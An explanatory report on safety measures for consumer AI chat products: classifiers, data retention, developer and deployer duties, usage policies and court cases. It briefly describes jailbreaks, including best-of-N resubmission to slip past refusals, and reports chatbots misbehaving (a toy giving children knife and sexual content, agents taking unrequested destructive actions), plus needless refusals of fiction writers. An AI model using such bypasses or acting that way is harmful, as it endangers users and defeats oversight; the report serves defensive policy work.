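# Responsible deployment of consumer AI chat products: usage policies, monitoring for misuse, and escalation to humans

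## What a consumer AI chat product is and where its safeguards sit

A consumer AI chat product is an app or website where the public can chat with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply to whatever a person types. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use them for homework, letters and software, and for medical worries and personal problems. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At that scale, a problem that affects one in a million users each week affects 1,200 people.

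A company that offers a consumer AI chat product has to decide which uses to allow, notice when someone goes beyond them, and bring in a person when software should not act alone. Often two companies share this work. The developer trains the model and offers it to others, and the deployer uses it to build a product for the public. OpenAI and Anthropic are developers that also run their own chat apps, known as first-party apps.

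A fictional deployer runs a health-information chat app with 2 million weekly users. All figures about the company are also fictional. The app explains conditions, medicines and common tests in plain language, and the company does not intend it to diagnose or prescribe.

### One message and the layers around it

Suppose a user of the health app asks, "How many of my sleeping tablets can I take at once?" Most people who ask this want to avoid a dosing mistake. A few are thinking about suicide, and among 2 million users there may be someone who is thinking about drugging another person's drink. All of them could type the same words, so no single safeguard can tell them apart.

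The account check happens before the user types anything, so the company has information only about the person: when the account was opened, whether it resembles one the company has banned, and how old the user probably is. Methods of finding out whether a user is a minor are called age assurance, and the result can change which safeguards apply later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18 get stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance and several other subjects. The account check places no limits on what an adult in good standing goes on to type.

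The app then combines the message with the deployer's instructions, called the system prompt, which is the only layer that tells the model what the product is for. A question about sleeping tablets is normal in a health app but out of place in a restaurant's support bot. The product's purpose also determines which rules apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review a recommendation about someone's own medication or dose before that person receives it, but doesn't require this for general information about how a treatment works. The health app's instructions should therefore have the model explain why sleeping tablets have dose limits, but leave the user's own dose to a pharmacist or doctor. Anthropic also requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

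Meanwhile, models called classifiers each score a message, conversation or account for signs of one kind of content or behavior. When a score passes a set threshold, the system raises a flag, an automated mark that something may need action. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each looking for a different harm. After a flag, the software can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it altogether. These systems have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words), so computing costs matter. Apparently for this reason, OpenAI's monitor for biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse has two tiers: a fast classifier picks out conversations on those topics, and a second model, trained to reason about safety rules, judges only those conversations and can block the reply. The real-time checks a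 message goes through therefore depend heavily on its subject. The tablets question, for example, would never reach the second tier, because it falls outside those topics.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests and to answer others in part, leaving out the dangerous detail. Only this layer can do better than pass or block a request. Asked about tablets, for example, the model can give general information, ask whether the user is all right and mention a crisis line. But people can bypass this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. On a fixed set of such attacks about high-risk biology, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and the newer GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. OpenAI built the attacks to defeat its earlier models and ran the test without its other safeguards, so the low figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. It does suggest how badly a model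 can do on its own against an attacker who has had time to search for a prompt that works.

Extra layers help only if they fail on different messages. OpenAI says it trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that probes of a model's internal computations caught things its external classifiers missed, and vice versa. Layered safeguards still miss some harmful requests, and tightening them can block more harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that a safeguarded configuration of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

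The reply now appears on the user's screen, perhaps before checks on it have finished. A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team writes in *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that most teams show the reply while the output check is still running, assuming that most replies are fine. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI instead pauses the text if the model's internal activity looks like the run-up to harmful content, until a separate check clears or blocks it.

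Some risks become visible only afterwards, when software scans the whole conversation or the account's history. Tonight's question reads differently if the same user wrote last week that life was not worth living. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A specially trained model writes them, and the company keeps them for a limited time. In tests on deliberately hard cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the share of such conversations that still goes wrong is unknown. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note could make the app needlessly cautious with someone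 who is not at risk.

Anthropic uses a related method, hierarchical summarization, to find misuse that looks harmless in any single message, such as an automated influence campaign. The software summarizes each interaction, then analyzes the summaries together. This kind of scanning happens too late to stop the first bad reply, but it may prevent later ones.

The last safeguard is human review, in which trained staff read a flagged conversation and decide what to do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case to someone with more authority or expertise. Moving a case from software to a person is also called escalation. Staff can weigh intent or recognize a novelist's research in a way that OpenAI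 concedes its automated systems may not, but they mostly see only what the software has sent them.

Scanning over time and human review both depend on stored text, and some business customers do not allow storage. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that for these customers the company keeps no prompts or replies, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and that its existing safety systems assess each interaction separately. If the health app had this kind of contract, only the deployer could connect tonight's question with last week's. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition for business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI instead previewed a system that looks for patterns in storage the customer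 controls and returns only an alert's category and severity. None of this affects people who use ChatGPT directly. Zero retention never applied to the consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

### Harmful users, users at risk and harmful products

The three possible readings of the tablets question call for different responses, and a company that runs them together will do damage.

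If a user means to poison someone, the company has to work against that user. It refuses the request, closes the account and, in grave cases, chooses to report the user to the police or another authority (a referral). OpenAI says it also bans the person's other accounts, tries to stop them from opening new ones, and notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others.

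Closing the account of a user who is thinking of suicide is the wrong response, because it punishes a person in trouble and ends a conversation that might have led to help. OpenAI says it responds by offering local crisis resources, encouraging the user to contact a professional or someone close and, in the most serious cases, directing them to emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may be notified. Adults can nominate someone for the same purpose through a feature announced in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Suicidal users are detected in much the same way as violent ones, by automated flags followed by trained reviewers, so the two groups have to be told apart at review or earlier. This is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's list of forbidden uses includes soliciting methods of suicide, and a reviewer who applied that rule mechanically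 would penalize the people who most need help.

In the remaining case, which is the most common, the user is careful and means no harm, but the app gives a wrong number. The product is at fault, so banning the user would not help. The company has to correct the answer, tell the people affected, and repair the model or the instructions. Sometimes it also needs a handoff, the transfer of a live conversation from the chatbot to a human agent. Classifiers that detect bad intent are of little use because the user's messages are innocent.

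Such cases have already reached tribunals and courts. Air Canada lost one after arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, was sued by the mother of a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after an intense relationship with one of them. A federal judge did not accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies, and the case settled in early 2026. The boy was both a user at risk and, by his mother's account, a user harmed by the product. People who don't use the product can also be harmed. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* mentions a Minnesota solar contractor who sued over false AI-generated reports about his sales practices.

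This category grows as chat products gain the ability to act, for instance through email or files. With Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for actions the user did not ask for, such as destructive changes or transfers of sensitive data, and can pause the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

Needless refusals are also a problem, though a less dramatic one. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Moderation at the Crossroads* describes fiction writers who ran into blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories. Users may also struggle to find out how to complain. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) examined the moderation policies of generative AI tools and found little detail on reporting bad output or making appeals.

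### How private chat differs from social media

Many of the people and methods in this field came from social media, where companies have moderated posts for about fifteen years. Some of that experience does not carry over to AI chat. *Speed-Running Content Moderation* describes how early classifiers analyzed words and images, and how users evaded them with misspelled slurs and text hidden in pictures. Teams then turned to behavior, especially the speed and pattern of resharing, and found these signals far more reliable.

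A chat with a model has no audience and no resharing. On a social network, the target of a threat or a bystander can report the post, but in a chat the only person present is usually the one who typed it. Account activity still provides some evidence, such as a sudden jump in use or several accounts acting in concert. Mostly, though, the company has to rely on the words themselves, which are unusually private. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that a person's AI account may be among the most personally sensitive accounts they ever have. Better detection generally means that software, and sometimes staff, read more of what people believed they were saying in confidence.

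The other large difference is that the product writes half of the conversation. A social network decides whether somebody else's post stays up, while a chat company can shape the answer before the user sees it. The chat company therefore has a much weaker claim to be a mere host.

*Speed-Running Content Moderation* concludes that training deserves most of the investment and that heavy reliance on output filters is a sign of failure at an earlier stage. Its author now works at Forum AI, which evaluates models' answers, and so has some stake in that view. The view is persuasive for users at risk and for wrong answers, where a better reply is most of the remedy, but it seems weaker for determined attackers. The jailbreak results above show how far training alone can fall short, and no single reply can reveal that one person is running ten accounts.

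### Four measures of a detector

Because there are no bystanders to report trouble, a company depends on its detectors and needs a way to state how good they are. Prevalence is the share of users or conversations that involve what the detector looks for, such as the share of the health app's users who express suicidal thoughts in a given week. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.

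Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate. Precision also depends on prevalence, so when real cases are rare, even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms. Recall is the hardest of the four to measure because the missed cases are in conversations that nobody has flagged, and a company can estimate their number only by checking a sample of those conversations too.

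## Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

Someone has to read that sample of unflagged conversations, and for the health app it isn't obvious whether that should be the deployer or the model's developer. The deployer built the app, but the developer's model generates the replies, and the developer may run its own detectors on the same traffic. If each company assumes the other is reading the sample, no one will read it.

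### What each company can see and change

Only the developer can retrain the model. It can also withdraw the model from a deployer. Because it sees traffic from many products, it can notice the same jailbreak appearing in a homework app and a dating app in one week, which neither deployer could. But it usually doesn't know who is typing. A request from the health app arrives as text plus the deployer's instructions, with no reliable sign of whether the user is 15 or 50.

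The deployer has the support staff and the users' accounts and histories, and it knows what its advertising promised. Because it controls the interface and the accounts, only the deployer can put a crisis line beside the chat window or write to users who were given the wrong dose limit for a medication. It can also rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, while retraining a model takes far longer.

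A sensible rule is to give each duty to the company that has both the information and the means to carry it out. The developer would then handle most expert misuse, and the deployer would handle most of what happens to ordinary users. But a three-person company may know its users well and still have nobody to answer an alert at 3 a.m. This is a good reason for developers to do more than the rule suggests, since a safeguard in the model reaches every product, including those whose makers wouldn't have added one. However, a safeguard designed without knowledge of the setting will be wrong for some products. For example, a limit on discussing dosages that suits a general chatbot would make a tool for pharmacists far less useful.

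### What the contracts pass to the deployer

In practice developers write the first draft of this division, because a deployer has to accept their terms to get the model.

Anthropic requires deployers to disclose the use of AI in consumer chatbots and in agents that deal with the public, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. They don't have to name Anthropic or the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, contain no separate disclosure clause, but they ban deceit and impersonation, which would presumably cover a bot posing as a human nurse. They also forbid stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials. A health app could plausibly break that rule with an avatar named "Dr. Sam" in a white coat.

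For products that serve minors, Anthropic refers deployers to separate guidelines and to the law. OpenAI prohibits specific uses, including exposing minors to graphic content, promoting unhealthy dieting to them, and underage sexual or violent roleplay. Under either policy, the deployer needs some idea of which users are minors, because the developer usually can't tell from the text.

Anthropic also holds whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what it does through tools, browsers and connected systems. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its own agentic features responsible for the agents' actions and for oversight appropriate to the possible consequences. If the health app added an agent that reordered prescriptions, and the agent ordered the wrong drug, the deployer could not excuse the error by saying that the model chose it. OpenAI's terms also state that its services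 are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and make the customer responsible for complying with medical law.

Financial liability follows the same pattern, at least in OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an undated text that a newer agreement has probably replaced. The customer is responsible for everything its end users do and for checking that the output is accurate. If a third party sues over the customer's app, the customer has to cover OpenAI's losses. The terms cap OpenAI's own liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the health app's deployer pays OpenAI $600,000 a year and a faulty answer leads to a $5 million claim. The deployer would normally bear at least $4.4 million of it, even if the fault lay in the model.

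OpenAI's newest requirement, in effect since November 20, 2026, is that any service giving third parties direct access to its models (a "model-access intermediary") must first get OpenAI's review and approval. An app that only runs on the models doesn't need approval, so the health app is exempt. It could lose the exemption if it started selling clinics direct access to the models to build their own chatbots. Anthropic bans unauthorized reselling, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

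By requiring prior approval for intermediaries, OpenAI has partly returned to an old practice. According to the policy's changelog, it used to review and register its customers' applications. It stopped making customers wait for approval in October 2022 and dropped registration two weeks later, relying on automated and manual monitoring instead. Monitoring works better when a developer can tell which product a request comes from. An intermediary may put hundreds of products behind one account, which is presumably why OpenAI has brought back approval for intermediaries and not for everyone.

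### What developers supply in return

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* offers deployers a free moderation tool, which scores text for unsafe content and can return its scores along with the model's reply. Otherwise, it mostly advises deployers to test their app adversarially before release, make users log in, have a person review outputs before they are used when the stakes are high, and have a person read the problems that users report.

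The safety identifier is probably the most useful tool OpenAI offers deployers. It is a code that the deployer attaches to every request from the same user. The code is usually a scrambled version of an email address or internal account number, so OpenAI can tell that two requests came from one person without learning who the person is.

Suppose that 40 of the health app's 2 million users spend a week asking how to make a toxin. If OpenAI has an identifier for each user, it can block those 40. Otherwise, it sees one customer repeatedly crossing its high-risk threshold. Under its procedure for GPT-5, OpenAI then returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the whole organization, and all 2 million users lose the app.

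Identifiers are optional, which is surprising given how much depends on them. OpenAI currently restricts or blocks them only for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so they don't help a user who is thinking of suicide. The company also cannot yet unblock an identifier, so a toxicology student blocked by mistake has no obvious way to regain access. The deployer has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, or the block achieves little.

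Anthropic has a similar feature in beta. A deployer can create a profile for an end user, or for a company it resells access to, and attach the profile to requests. Anthropic's *User Profiles* notes that Anthropic does not verify the details, such as country and account status, so their accuracy depends on the deployer's own checks.

For agents, OpenAI also lets deployers retrieve alerts about possibly unintended data transfers, data access or destructive actions. Each alert normally includes a short explanation, but the explanation is empty for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep.

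### How the route of access changes what a developer sees

Scanning over time requires stored text, and how much of it a developer holds depends on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker resubmits one prompt hundreds of times with small changes, hoping that some version gets past the refusals. A detector that checks each attempt separately will miss the pattern.

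In a first-party app, the developer holds the account, the text and the history. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the storage periods for the Claude app. A chat that the user deletes disappears from the history at once and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to 2 years and the classifier's scores for up to 7. Users who allow training on their chats agree to let Anthropic store them in de-identified form for up to 5 years.

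Most deployers connect through the developer's programming interface (API), which gives the developer the text of conversations but not the users' identities. OpenAI keeps monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law or protection from harm requires it. Anthropic's terms are less clear. Its *How long do you store my organization's data?* promises deletion within 30 days, except for flagged material, which has retention periods of 2 and 7 years. But its *API and data retention* states that for most models the company does not retain prompts and replies by default. Deployers that may need past conversations should keep their own copies.

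Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its most capable models applies by default on every route, and its *Covered Models* now lists Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's staff cannot ordinarily read the stored text. After a flag, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and each time they do is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

Cloud resellers add a third company to the division of responsibility. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, its staff may read what classifiers flag, and it does not share the stored text with Anthropic. AWS says elsewhere that model developers cannot access Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts, though an apparently older AWS text allows it to give them anonymized classifier statistics. Anthropic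 therefore sets the storage rule, but Amazon reviews the traffic. Someone whom Anthropic has banned from the Claude app could keep asking the same questions through a health app on Bedrock, and Anthropic would have no text to connect the two.

Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and the company that manages the version also processes the data. Because the cloud's name doesn't show which company that is, a deployer should find out which version it has bought before an incident, so that it knows which company to call.

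The zero-retention agreements that some business customers have affect responsibility as well as privacy. OpenAI makes customers who choose them responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. Even under such an agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to 2 years. OpenAI may withdraw the arrangement from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

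Both developers are now building compromises. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of that data for serious misuse and sends flags to the customer's staff, without requiring a human reviewer at Anthropic. OpenAI's version also lets the customer investigate, and passes OpenAI only the limited signal described earlier. A bank with a trained security team may well investigate flags better than an outsider. The approach is weak when the deployer ignores its flags or is itself responsible for the misuse.

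While Anthropic introduces the system, it is temporarily offering Fable models without storage to eligible customers for their own internal business applications. On Bedrock, this offer ends on December 31, 2026. A health app for the public does not seem to qualify, but it may not need to, because Anthropic recommends a separate arrangement for organizations that handle protected health information under the US privacy law HIPAA. That arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion.

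Longer storage by the developer would not save the health app much work. Anthropic's examples of misuse are cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials. They do not include a user in despair or one who has just read a wrong dose, so the deployer should assume that it has to find these people itself.

### Who answers in law

A contract between two companies cannot settle what either of them owes to the user or the state.

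The European Union's AI Act gives some of this field's terms different meanings. Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system professionally under its own authority. The company behind the health app is therefore a provider, even though it hasn't trained a model, because it offers a system under its own name. OpenAI or Anthropic is the provider of the general-purpose model inside the app. A hospital that used the app with its patients would be the deployer.

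The difference matters because Article 50 places the duty of chatbot disclosure on the system's provider, here the health app's company. The company must design the app so that people learn they are interacting with AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, including rules for high-risk systems and, for products already on the market, the marking of AI-generated content, but not chatbot disclosure. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's contract has no exception for obvious cases, but a clear notice at the start of every chat should satisfy both the contract and Article 50.

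The case usually cited on the accuracy of a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another.

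The sum is small, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But its reasoning is easy to apply to newer systems, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the outcome did not depend on it. By that reasoning, if the chat in the health app gave a wrong answer about dose limits, a correct page elsewhere in the app would be a poor defense.

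*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether companies that supply technology for a chat app can be liable along with the company that runs it. Megan Garcia, the mother in the Character.AI case described earlier, also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the product. In May 2025 the federal judge allowed her claims that the app was a defective product to proceed where they concerned its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also allowed claims against Google as the maker of a component and for aiding Character.AI.

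The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable. The ruling shows only that such a claim can survive a first attempt to have it dismissed. It may not apply to an ordinary developer that sells access to thousands of customers, because Google's alleged ties to Character.AI were much closer. Developers still have some reason to worry, and a deployer's promise to cover their losses is worth little if the deployer cannot pay.

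### When a developer cuts off a deployer

In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of AI toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where in a home to look for knives and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, carried out a safety review, and resumed sales before the end of the month.

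Whatever OpenAI's monitoring or FoloToy's testing had picked up, neither company took public action until outside testers from PIRG had talked to the bear. The setting probably explains part of this. Instructions for lighting a match are harmless to most adults, and a classifier that scores the words has no basis for flagging them unless it also takes into account that the speaker is a toy. FoloToy knew its product was a toy, and an hour of conversation with it might have been enough to find the problem.

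The case also shows that suspension, the developer's strongest penalty, is a blunt one. It stops the good answers along with the bad, and the deployer can still move to another company's model. If a developer suspended the health app, some of its 2 million users would lose it while they were frightened and looking for help. The deployer should therefore have a fallback that works without any model, such as a fixed page with crisis lines and a pharmacist's number. It should also have someone check the inbox where the developer sends warnings, since a warning could otherwise go unread for a week.

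### Duties for the health app

The division below assumes the health app uses a developer's own API on standard terms. "Both" means each company does a different part of the job.

| Duty | Who | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | Developer | The deployer reports failures it finds |
| Define what the app is for | Deployer | Writes the system prompt and tests it in long conversations |
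| Tell users that they are talking to AI | Deployer | Shows a notice at the start of every chat |
| Find out which users are minors | Deployer | Applies the developer's rules for minors and the law |
| Have a qualified person review personal medical advice | Deployer | Otherwise limits the app to general information |
| Detect attempts to make weapons | Both | The developer runs classifiers; the deployer sends safety identifiers |
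| Notice users at risk and connect them with help | Both | The developer trains the model's replies; the deployer watches accounts and provides the help |
| Keep the text needed to connect conversations | Deployer | Does not count on the developer's copy |
| Correct wrong answers | Both | The deployer fixes its instructions and tells those affected; the developer repairs the model |
| Supervise agents | Both | The deployer sets limits and reviews actions; the developer sends alerts |
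| Keep out banned users | Both | The developer blocks the identifier; the deployer closes the account and prevents a new one |
| Report child sexual abuse material | Both | Each meets its own legal duty |
| Answer complaints | Deployer | Passes faults in the model to the developer |
| Act against a deployer that breaks the rules | Developer | The deployer reads the warnings and keeps a fallback ready |

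## Writing a usage policy that can be enforced

Several duties in that table exist only because a developer wrote them into its usage policy. A usage policy is a contractually binding set of rules on what people may use a model or product for. Developers write one for everyone who uses their models, and a deployer can add stricter rules for its own app. OpenAI and Anthropic both recently revised their policies. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on October 8, and the changes took effect on November 12. OpenAI published its revision on October 21, effective November 20.

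A rule is enforceable if two trained people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it breaks the rule, and if the company has already decided how to respond when it does. Many rules in the published policies don't meet this standard, perhaps unavoidably, since the same wording has to cover a homework app and a hospital. Whoever applies a rule to a particular product has to specify what counts as a violation and what happens after one.

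### Bans, conditions and exceptions

Both developers ban some uses outright. For example, nobody may use their models to sexualize children, even with human review. That ban is fairly easy to apply because the violation is usually clear from the text itself. Bans that depend on the user's purpose are harder to apply. Anthropic now forbids creating networks of websites disguised as independent sources to influence the answers that search engines and AI systems give. A page written for such a network can look just like ordinary marketing copy, so a reviewer needs to know about the other sites to recognize the violation.

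A broad ban saves reviewers from having to judge honesty, but it also restricts legitimate users. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited all promotion of a candidate, party or issue, as well as lobbying. In *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic conceded that this had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, and it narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the 2025 and 2026 texts and found that the specific ban on targeting voters by their personal data has since been removed. OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying, even when they are honest. A patients' group that wants help with a truthful letter to a legislator about drug prices is therefore allowed it under Anthropic's policy but arguably in breach of OpenAI's.

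OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, this might cover outside testers like PIRG, the group that tested FoloToy's teddy bear.

Other uses are acceptable only under certain conditions, such as review by a professional. These conditions make useful products possible, but a developer can rarely tell from the conversation alone whether they are met. An answer about a rash doesn't show whether a nurse read it before the patient did. To find out, the developer has to ask the deployer for records, and a deployer that keeps none will have trouble defending itself.

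Some usage policies allow exceptions for approved users. OpenAI may lift certain restrictions for a specific partner, and only for a specific use, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. National security and law enforcement work needs this kind of approval, and even then OpenAI says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, or decisions over the use of force without appropriate human judgment. Anthropic can also adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers.

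Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program adjust the real-time safeguards without changing the rules. Anthropic already permits security testing with the system owner's consent, but its automated safeguards may still block some of that work, presumably because an attacker could send the same request. Anthropic therefore states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation. When a legitimate user keeps getting blocked, someone should find out whether the rule or the safeguard is the obstacle before asking for an exception.

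The December 2024 version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bases exceptions on the content rather than on whether the user is an approved partner. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This suits a novelist, who is unlikely to apply to a partner program. It also gives reviewers a good deal of discretion, so two reviewers may well reach different decisions about similar content.

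### Anthropic's high-risk rules

Anthropic's most detailed conditions apply to what it calls high-risk AI recommendations, which are advice to individuals, or decisions about them, in the following eleven areas.

| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights, liability or specific legal matter; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis; starting, stopping or changing a treatment or dose; interpreting a person's symptoms or test results |
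| Finance | Recommending specific investments to a person; advice on their taxes |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or setting the terms of a loan; credit scores used for this |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding claims and coverage, canceling |
| Housing | Deciding or ranking applications; starting an eviction or foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening and hiring; promotion, pay, shifts, evaluation and discipline |
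| Education and credentials | Admissions, decisive exams other than multiple choice, professional licenses, findings of misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Priority on waiting lists; eligibility for a treatment or program |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility and amounts, including suspension |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative and arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

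Criminal justice is missing from the list because Anthropic bans such decisions altogether.

In these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before the individual receives it as advice or the company acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, a license where the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The reviewer also stays responsible for its accuracy. The company must clearly tell the individual that AI was used.

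Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully", and a deployer could easily comply on paper without really reviewing the answers. A nurse who approves 200 answers an hour, for example, spends an average of 18 seconds on each. A company that wants real review should set a minimum time per case and track how often reviewers change anything. If they have approved 5,000 answers in a row without changes, the model may be very good, but it is at least as likely that they aren't reading the answers.

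The exclusions matter as much as the list of high-risk uses. Anthropic does not apply its high-risk rules to general information that doesn't consider an individual's circumstances, wellness content on subjects like sleep and exercise, or explanations of a diagnosis or decision that a qualified person has already given. The rules also exclude internal drafts, research, and the application of a fixed formula when the model exercises no judgment about the person.

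Anthropic also waives human review, where the law allows, for four kinds of decision that wholly favor the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. If someone claims $1,000, the software may pay $1,000 on its own, but a person must review an offer of $900. This is presumably because a wrongful refusal hurts somebody who may be unable to fight it, while a wrongful payment mostly costs the institution money. Loans are not among the four, which makes sense because approving a loan that the borrower can't repay may harm the borrower. However, reviewers who see only proposed refusals will never notice a pattern of mistaken approvals.

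These rules have become more usable over time. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* introduced them in 2024 for products built on its API. The 2024 text had seven broad categories, and the one for healthcare covered anything "affecting healthcare decisions, medical diagnosis, patient care, or medical guidance", which arguably included an appointment reminder. The current text lists acts that a reviewer can look for in a conversation, such as adjusting a dose. The scope has also changed. In August 2025 Anthropic said that the requirements applied only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. Under the 2026 text, the scope depends on whether the recommendation concerns an individual, so an employer's internal tool for ranking job applicants is now clearly covered. Rijo points out that automated news content is no longer on the list.

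Anthropic has added separate conditions for hardware that acts without human approval. If the health app connected Claude to an insulin pump, a qualified person would need to be able to monitor the pump and stop it at any time, and a controller independent of the model would have to enforce the dose limits.

### OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions

OpenAI covers much of the same material in one sentence and a list. It bans the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". An action, such as a hiring decision or a bank transfer, is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similarly important interests. OpenAI lists twelve example areas, including medicine, housing, employment, insurance and migration.

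The October 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies referred to high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the new wording as a clarification. The clarification is useful because agents can now file a form or move money without anyone making what would normally be called a decision.

OpenAI's rule omits most of the detail in Anthropic's. It doesn't specify the reviewer's qualifications, require disclosure, or exempt favorable outcomes. An insurer that automatically pays claims in full complies with Anthropic's policy, but under OpenAI's it may need a human reviewer, since a payment can materially affect someone's interests. Google's 2024 policy is looser than either on this point. It covers only automated decisions with a material detrimental impact on individual rights, and it requires human "supervision", which one employee monitoring a dashboard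 might satisfy.

Anthropic's version is better for a deployer that wants to know in advance whether its product complies. OpenAI's broader sentence may catch harmful uses that nobody thought to list. A deployer that uses both companies' models should probably write one internal rule that takes the stricter position on each point, requiring a qualified reviewer and disclosure and giving approvals no automatic exemption.

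### Approving products in advance or watching them afterwards

OpenAI's former approval system appears from its changelog to have been detailed. In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed, and two weeks later it added case-by-case requirements. By November 2021, it had listed uses it would almost always approve. Registration, the last part of the system, ended on November 9, 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

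Approval in advance catches faults in a product's purpose and design. A reviewer who looked at the health app before launch could ask who would respond to a suicidal user and delay the launch until the company had a plan. But the reviewer would miss a symptom checker added six months later, and wouldn't see what individual users type. Applicants can also lie. Approval is also slow unless the developer has enough reviewers. If one reviewer can assess 10 applications a day, a developer that receives 1,000 a day needs 100 reviewers, and small companies have to wait if it has fewer than that.

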